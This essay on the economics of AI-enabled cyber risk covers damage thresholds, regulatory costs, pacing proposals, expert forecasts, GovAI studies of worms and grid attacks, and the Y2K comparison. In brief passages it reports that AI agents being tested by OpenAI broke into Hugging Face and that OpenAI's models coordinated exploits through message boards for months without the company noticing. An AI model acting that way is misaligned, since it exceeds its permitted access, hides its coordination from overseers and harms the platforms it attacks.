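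However, restricting a dangerous AI ability can be impractical even when defending against it is expensive. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, models running on ordinary home computers will eventually pose today's most serious risks, and he notes that many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling. If a dangerous ability has no affordable defence and keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, a government may eventually have to choose between mass surveillance and leaving the public vulnerable. That is a good reason to look for a defence before anyone develops the ability, and to delay its development until someone finds one. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, which would have to get stricter every year.

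### Damage thresholds

AI companies make a small version of this choice in their safety policies when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. Some companies define these thresholds partly by the damage a model could do. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI counted thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, as severe harm.

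Lukosiute and colleagues produced their $500 billion estimate of cybercrime costs to convert such dollar thresholds into percentage increases. An additional $100 billion a year would be an increase of about 20%, $10 billion would be 2%, and $1 billion would be 0.2%. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of their confidence interval.

| Added cost per year | Baseline of $100bn | Baseline of $500bn | Baseline of $1tn |
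|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10bn | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1bn | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A threshold of $100 billion could mean that AI has doubled the cost of cybercrime or raised it by a tenth, depending on the baseline. The $500 billion baseline also includes $100 billion of defence spending. If a company's threshold covers only damage, the baseline falls to $400 billion, and AI would have to raise losses by 25% to reach the threshold.

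Nobody could detect a 0.2% rise in losses from the data, because losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025 for a mixture of reasons. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that even the larger increases wouldn't be directly detectable, so a company has to predict the damage from tests of the model and other evidence rather than wait for crime figures.

The wording of a damage threshold matters as much as the amount. Company policies mostly concern single disasters, but the damage from cybercrime comes from millions of small incidents. Lukosiute and colleagues note that even WannaCry cost no more than about $10 billion, a small fraction of cybercrime's annual total. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its threshold at more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals steal an extra $50 billion in small sums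 might never meet that threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, and its reference to large-scale sophisticated attacks could include many smaller ones.

Responsibility is also hard to divide. If five companies' models each add $20 billion, the total reaches $100 billion, although no single model comes close to that amount. A model may help defenders too, so a company has to decide whether $120 billion of extra crime still counts when the same model prevents $60 billion.

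No single threshold suits every safeguard, because safeguards differ widely in cost. For the hypothetical developer described earlier, the redesigned filter cost about $220 million a year in computing and users' lost time. It would pay for itself by preventing 0.06% of the $400 billion in losses, so a company that waited for $100 billion of damage before switching it on would wait far too long. Withholding a model that would earn $10 million a day costs the developer $3.65 billion a year, plus whatever its customers lose, so it would have to prevent at least 0.9% of the $400 billion.

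### What compliance costs

US federal agencies normally have to estimate costs and benefits before they issue a rule that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. Congress doesn't need an estimate to pass a law, and a president doesn't need one to sign an executive order. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so it didn't require an estimate either.

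The European Union estimated the cost of its AI Act before adopting it in 2024. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system worth about €170,000, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

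The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that the estimate didn't account for how few systems the requirements would cover. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. If the true share is 10%, applying the cost to every system overstates the total tenfold. The two sides in the Golden Dome dispute also disagreed mostly about what they were pricing.

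The supporting study also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. Building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year in upkeep. The set-up cost alone exceeds the value of the product for a company that sells one €170,000 system, but it is at most 2% of sales for a company that sells 100. Many companies already have such procedures, which an estimate of the incremental cost should exclude.

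The Commission put most of the costs in euros but described the main benefits, safety and protection of people's rights, only in words. A break-even calculation can partly make up for the missing figures. If verification and the other requirements cost €14,500 per system, and a badly built system would do €1 million of harm, the rules break even if they lower the chance of that harm by about 1.5 percentage points.

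None of these figures applies to the most advanced models, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose AI after the Commission had made its proposal. Some costs of those rules, such as an auditor's fee, are easy to predict. The profit a company loses by holding back a model is harder to predict because it depends on what its rivals release in the meantime.

### Grants, an order and a letter

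Budgets for hardening have mostly been based on the money available. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is completing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of models themselves and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba does not estimate how much money any of these areas needs. If all of the grant money went to the physical biodefences, it would cover about a quarter of their cost for one year.

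The Foundation also expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that sum covers medical research as well as AI resilience. Zaremba doesn't say how the money will be divided or by when it will be spent, so describing the full sum as the budget for AI resilience overstates what the Foundation has promised.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It also creates a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and coordinate patches. The order contains no cost estimate and provides no new money. It directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have spare funds, and makes everything else subject to funding from Congress.

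A clearinghouse could be cheap, since checking every flaw Mythos had reported by September would cost about $10.5 million. The order doesn't fund the more expensive work of installing the patches.

The order also invites developers to give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. If each day delayed $10 million of profit, the 60 days removed from the draft would have cost a developer $600 million. Those days would have been worth the cost if they let defenders prevent 0.3% of the $200 billion that organisations lose to cybercrime each year. The order shows no sign of such a comparison, though officials may have made one privately.

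In August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warns that there is limited time before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. More than 100 organisations had signed it, including banks, insurers and security vendors (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026)). The letter urges governments to fund essential services that lack staff, and AI companies to provide "significant funding". It names no sum and isn't based on a cost estimate. Some signatories would receive part of any money spent.

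The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems. Giving each of them one security analyst at $200,000 a year would cost about $11 billion a year, or $1.1 billion if ten organisations shared each analyst. This rough estimate leaves out equipment, and there may not be 56,000 qualified people to hire. It still suggests that the OpenAI Foundation's grants would need to be at least eight times as large to pay for this alone, and that whether small organisations share staff affects the cost more than analysts' salaries do.

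### Paying for time

Pacing proposals apply the argument about buffers to the whole industry. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Axios, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

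By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's six-week training delay cost between $19 million and $710 million for each day it postponed dangerous capabilities. If those capabilities would add $100 billion a year to expected losses, postponing them is worth $274 million a day. Whether the delay was worth its cost therefore depends on what Anthropic's idle computers would have earned. Counting pandemics or loss of control would raise the value of each day, but that value would fall to almost nothing if a rival released a similar model on time.

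Researchers from IFP, writing in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides, especially if the government designs the rules badly. They want any intervention to target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. IFP also recommends investing in AI resilience to make use of the extra time that pacing would provide.

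David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In remarks quoted by Axios, he argues that big labs can afford the fixed costs but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are fixed costs, while legal liability grows with what a product does.

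The charge is plausible for paperwork. If reports, audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The EU's figures for quality management follow the same pattern. By contrast, a company loses most from the waiting period when its newest model is much better than anything its rivals can use, and a small firm that adapts other people's models loses little. A leading laboratory would therefore be unwise to ask for a waiting period if it wanted only to burden its competitors.

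Legislators could exempt small developers, which would answer much of the objection. But small models can be dangerous too, and any size limit protects less as the same capabilities fit into smaller models. An exemption that is safe now may stop being safe within three years unless society has built defences by then.

Sacks prefers product liability. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous claims anyway. An advantage of liability is that it gives the company a reason to estimate the damage to other people, without requiring a regulator to do so. The company in the data centre example would have bought the extra security if it had to pay for everyone's losses from a theft.

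Liability stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion can't compensate anyone for a $16 trillion pandemic beyond its own worth, so it has reason to ignore 94% of the loss. Victims would also have to prove that its model caused the pandemic. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that complying with a new law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. These positions count against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, since a company using regulation to protect itself would want relief from both lawsuits and stricter state laws.

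Zvi, a blogger who favours stronger measures than Amodei's, criticises the plan because he suspects a reluctant company could easily game any requirements for risk reports. If he is right, the reports could cost small developers a large share of their revenue without lowering anyone's expected loss.

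## How far can these numbers be trusted?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many people took the break-in as a sign of much worse to come. The economist Tyler Cowen thought most of them had offered little argument for this. In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he asked them to explain how to measure, two or three years later, how much AI break-ins had added to cybersecurity costs. He also asked for their forecast of that figure and a list of any shares they had sold short, or bet would fall in price.

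In Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?*, Cowen cites two estimates of the added costs. He calls the first, a partial estimate, realistic but modest compared with the alarm about AI. The second is an extra $100 billion a year worldwide, which is a 20% rise and equals 0.09% of world GDP. He suggests, half joking, that every expression of despair about AI should carry a footnote giving the expected cost as a percentage of GDP.

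### The missing "if"

The $100 billion and the 20% match a calculation by Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, which is probably their source. The researchers converted damage thresholds into percentages of their baseline cost of cybercrime, so the 20% means only that if AI added $100 billion a year, cybercrime would cost 20% more. They also calculated 2% for $10 billion, and neither figure is a forecast.

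Cowen also mentions estimates that Brad Carson, a former US congressman, produced with AI agents. Carson thinks they disagree, but Cowen says they don't, because all he wants is exact numbers as a share of GDP. Cowen also points to estimates by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys superforecasters and AI experts, collected forecasts of this kind in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's predictions of the losses that victims will report to the FBI if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. The last column below is a simple extrapolation that assumes losses keep growing as they did between 2022 and 2025, when they doubled from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion.

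| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25bn | $31bn | $27bn |
| 2028 | $35bn | $50bn | $43bn |
| 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | $87bn |

By 2031, losses are below the recent trend even in the rapid-progress forecast. The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, but the slow-progress forecast would come true only if losses grew about half as fast as they have recently.

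The two scenarios differ by $24 billion in 2031. Multiplying by 3.8 to cover the whole world and adjusting for unreported losses gives about $100 billion if victims report 90% of their losses, and about $910 billion if they report 10%. The true share is probably closer to 10%, so the experts seem to expect a larger effect than the $100 billion that Cowen cites. The difference also leaves out whatever AI adds to crime when progress is slow, because both scenarios include AI.

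### Reading the cost off a market price

Cowen would prefer numbers tied to market data. In Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers*, he starts from Munich Re's forecast that cyber insurance premiums will nearly double by 2030, and infers that cyber costs might very roughly double too. But premiums also grow when more companies buy insurance, so they could double without any increase in crime. They could also fail to reflect a real increase, because losses that no policy covers don't affect the price of insurance. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that a body that writes standard insurance contracts has released a template excluding damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims.

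Cowen combines the premium forecast with the insurance broker Aon's forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027. He warns that this share doesn't determine the losses, but in the next sentence he calls it "the 20% rise". Criminals could use AI to polish the wording of a fifth of their emails and steal no more than before, or use it in 1% of attacks and double the total loss.

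Cowen accepts that costs rising 13% a year fit both an optimistic story, in which defenders eventually catch up, and a pessimistic one, in which costs keep rising until the economy collapses. The pessimistic story would take a long time. If world output grew by 5% a year including inflation, cyber costs starting at $500 billion would take about 43 years to reach a tenth of world output. People who worry about AI mostly fear a sudden break from the trend, which a steady growth rate can't represent.

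Share prices are even less direct evidence. *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices* (Cowen, 2026) quotes Williams, a journalist, who observes that shares in security firms moved more in 2020–22 and 2022–23 than in recent weeks, and that nobody read those earlier moves as a sign of AI catastrophe. Yet CrowdStrike's price more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings, and the Hindustan Times article attributes some of the demand for such shares to fear of AI-enabled hacking. Both observations can be true because CrowdStrike is only one company in the sector. A security firm's share price also depends on the profits investors expect, which could fall even during a crime wave if customers got good defences cheaply from an AI model. Cowen calls the share prices "hardly the final word" and is more pessimistic than they imply.

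His request for short positions is less reasonable. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that people who worry about AI safety expect the technology to become enormously powerful, so they mostly advise him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or bet that the whole stock market will soar. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and a 90% chance that shares triple. The investor should still buy shares, because money would be useless if everyone died. Insurance has the same problem, because the insurer would no longer exist to pay the claim.

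Smaller disasters are different because people can bet on them. In the Hindustan Times article's example, someone who expects a wave of ruinous hacks next year could bet against the debt of regional banks. Cowen can fairly ask why that person hasn't made the bet, although a lack of money or a dislike of financial risk would be a good enough answer.

### An isolated demand for rigour?

Zvi, in *AI #181*, calls Cowen's challenge an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that it holds opponents to a standard not applied elsewhere. He argues that the numbers Cowen requests have little to do with the danger he has in mind. He thinks that if he correctly predicted a 200% rise in cybersecurity costs and made a fortune from it, almost nobody would take the risk of extinction more seriously, and Cowen wouldn't either. Cowen had anticipated this complaint, writing that frightened people should be eager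 to supply the rigour without anyone demanding it.

Zvi is right that the cost of ordinary cybercrime in 2028 would be weak evidence about extinction, and would test the forecaster more than the theory. But he also grants that these are good questions with practical uses, and he and Cowen disagree less on that point than their tone suggests. A government deciding whether to pay for security staff at rural hospitals needs an estimate of ordinary losses, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

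It is dangerous to use a small estimate of ordinary losses to dismiss the large risk, or to treat the lack of any estimate as reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an earlier reply to Cowen, objects to the second mistake. Its author put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 33%, so he thought things would probably turn out well, but he didn't accept uncertainty as a reason to think so.

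### What an average leaves out

Suppose that AI adds $100 billion to the world's losses in a normal year, but that each year also has a 1% chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion:

*99% × $100 billion = $99 billion*

*1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion*

The expected loss is $299 billion a year, three times the loss in 99 years out of 100. If the yearly chance of disaster were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $498 billion, but the chance of a decade without a disaster would fall only from 90% to 82%.

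The disaster in this example has a fixed size, but real disasters vary in size. The expected loss depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. In the next table, an event that does $10 billion of damage has a 10% chance each year. In the middle column, events ten times as damaging are 20 times as rare, and in the last column they are only five times as rare.

| Damage | Expected yearly loss, 20 times as rare | Expected yearly loss, 5 times as rare |
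|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $2bn |
| $1tn | $0.25bn | $4bn |
| $10tn | $0.13bn | $8bn |
| $100tn | $0.06bn | $16bn |
| Total | $1.9bn | $31bn |

Economists say a risk has a fat tail when the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. In the last column, the tail is so fat that half of the total comes from an event with a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,000. Adding one more row would double the total, so the estimate depends on how many rows the analyst includes. The smallest events, which supply nearly all the data, are equally common in both columns.

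In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. People have to estimate how variable a risk is from a limited record, so they must allow for having underestimated the spread. This makes the tail of their forecast fat even if the true tail is thin. Weitzman combined this with the idea that a dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Under Jones's assumption about the value of money, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their consumption, 10,000 times as much after a loss of 99%, and another 100 times as much with each further tenfold drop. Unless each tenfold drop is more than 100 times as rare as the one before, the expected value of an extra dollar has no limit. The analysis would then imply that people should give up almost everything today to have slightly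 more in the worst future.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He took the infinite result as a warning that how an analyst treats the most extreme cases, for example by capping the possible loss, can determine the answer. He didn't conclude that societies should spend everything they have.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. People don't behave as if a dollar's value rose that way, since they accept small risks of death for a quicker journey. Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued that if the value of a dollar has a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. He added that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't give up most of its income to avoid each of them.

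These objections show that the answer isn't infinite, but the warning still holds. AI has a very short record, and even with a cap on losses, the answer may be very large. Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* argues that the trillions invested in AI are small beside stakes worth quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. The lower figure follows from a standard value of $10 million per life, which makes the lives of 8 billion people worth $80 quadrillion. But a policy is worth only the part of the risk that it removes. If a defence cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, it is worth $80 billion on this reckoning, which would justify a lot of spending on security but not giving up trillions.

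### Measuring the worst cyberattacks

GovAI published two studies in July 2026 that try to replace general fear of huge cyberattacks with specific cases. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) look at worms (malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or lock data. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and that NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine in the same year, did about $10 billion. With modest changes to the code, either might have done around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

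Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such code an elite exploit, meaning that it can take full control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They conclude that writing one is the main obstacle to launching a worm like these, and much harder than the remaining work.

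Together with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit within three months. By default, they were to assume anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

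In the second world, the median chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in the first. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model that combines attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the damage they could do. It gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This is lower at least partly because the model covers only the first major attack.

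These results are also conditional, though the condition now looks closer to being met. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition has been met, because nobody has released Mythos without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it. If the Chinese models that companies were using by September are as capable as Small Wars Journal claims, the condition may already have been met.

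The respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Individuals' willingness is also hard to estimate. The survey suggests that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers in the world. If a quarter of them could write an elite exploit, an average of one attack a year would require only one of those 2,500 to 25,000 people to launch a worm each year, a fraction too small for a survey of twenty people to measure. Individuals regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when it was easier, which gives some reason for concern.

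The second study, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, is more reassuring. It estimates that an attack on the grid would do $100 billion of damage only if it left around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The $100 billion comes to about $140 per person per day and covers only economic damage. At the US health department's value of a statistical life, about 7,100 deaths would double the total.

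The grid study finds no single skill that AI could supply to make a $100 billion attack possible. Attackers would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A model that let amateurs do this would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. GovAI therefore concludes that a $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and that a $10 billion attack may be more useful.

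This reasoning assumes that coordination will remain difficult for small groups. Zvi reports that OpenAI's models had been coordinating their exploits through message boards for months before the company understood what was happening. Breaking into computers is much easier than disabling hundreds of pieces of grid equipment for a week, but planners shouldn't count on a shortage of skilled teams to protect the grid for long.

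Both studies look at attacks that someone could date and count. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* describes a slower disaster, in which attackers can cheaply break into most software for a few years and companies respond by withdrawing products and removing features. The essay doesn't estimate the cost, but if the disaster reduced world output by 2% for three years, the loss would be about $6.8 trillion. Crime statistics would leave out most of this loss, because companies would lose the use of their software without anyone stealing from them. The GovAI cybercrime baseline would leave it out too, since it excludes indirect costs.

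### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, it has an even chance of happening by 2035.

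The 62% is the chance of an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance of a $100 billion disaster. One serious train crash caused by an AI error could be enough. At $14.1 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $705 million, which is about 140 times less than $100 billion. A 62% chance by 2050 is equivalent to about 4% a year. The expected loss would be $28 million a year if every qualifying event only just reached 50 deaths, and $4 billion a year if every one only just reached $100 billion.

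Another survey question, about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, is closer to what worries people like Zvi. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Suppose such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $340 trillion, and a 1% to 5% chance of it gives an expected loss of $3.4 trillion to $17 trillion. Spread over the years to 2050 without discounting, that is roughly $140 billion to $690 billion a year for the United States alone.

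A worried person could therefore give Cowen his footnote, with an estimate of about 0.5% to 2% of US GDP, all of it from an event that probably won't happen. This is many times the 0.09% in the footnote for $100 billion, but far less certain, because no forecaster has a record of predicting catastrophes on this scale. Some respondents thought that smaller disasters would push governments into acting before a larger one happened. The estimate would be worth refining, but it would defeat the purpose to wait for data to confirm it.

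### Was the year-2000 problem worth fixing?

If governments pay for defences and no disaster follows, they may still not know whether they needed the defences. The year-2000 problem is a well-known example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate interest, reject valid cards or stop working. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs, roughly 1% of one year's GDP. Gartner estimated that worldwide spending would be $300 billion to $600 billion.

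Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and there was no wave of power cuts or bank failures. The Pentagon temporarily could not process information from some of its spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

A US Senate committee concluded that the Y2K repairs had averted a crisis, but the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money had been wasted. He pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea, along with many schools and small firms, had done far less and also had few problems.

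Quiggin was right to compare people who spent a lot with people who didn't, because a country that had fixed everything would have had a quiet night whether or not the fixes were needed. But his comparison can't settle whether they were needed, because the countries that did less benefited from corrected software that others had paid for, and some relied less on old computer systems. The $100 billion also overstates the incremental cost, because part of it bought new equipment that companies would soon have needed anyway.

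People still argue about the spending partly because they judge it as a whole. Fixing the systems that move money between banks could easily have been worth many times its cost, while checking the clock in every office computer was worth almost nothing, and a national total combines the two.

Hindsight will probably help even less with AI than with the year-2000 bug, because AI-related attacks have no known date and attackers can look for another way in when a weakness is fixed. Governments can get better evidence by planning the comparison in advance. If a country can afford a security analyst for only half of its rural hospitals in the first year, officials could choose those hospitals by lottery and then compare attacks, downtime and deaths between the two groups. This would do more to answer Cowen's request for a method than another forecast of the world total would, though it couldn't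 measure protection against a disaster that never happened.

### Checking a published figure

Figures from companies that sell protection deserve suspicion, but most of the errors here came from people with nothing to sell. A reader can catch many of them with a few checks:

- Look for a missing "if". The extra $100 billion a year probably began as a calculation of what a given rise would mean, and became an estimate when Cowen quoted it.
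- Ask what a percentage is a percentage of. Aon's 20% was a share of attacks, and Cowen went on to call it a rise.
- Read both halves of any threshold that contains an "or". The 62% forecast covers events far smaller than $100 billion.
- Find out whether an average includes rare disasters, and how large a disaster the analyst was willing to consider.
- When a figure comes from a market, work out what the buyers were paying for. Insurance premiums can rise because more firms want cover, and shares can fall because of competition.
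- Check when forecasters gave their answers. The people who expected AI to help hackers write elite exploits in 2029 or 2031 hadn't seen Mythos.
- Before deciding that a defence worked or wasted money, look for people who went without it, and ask whether they were relying on someone else's repairs.
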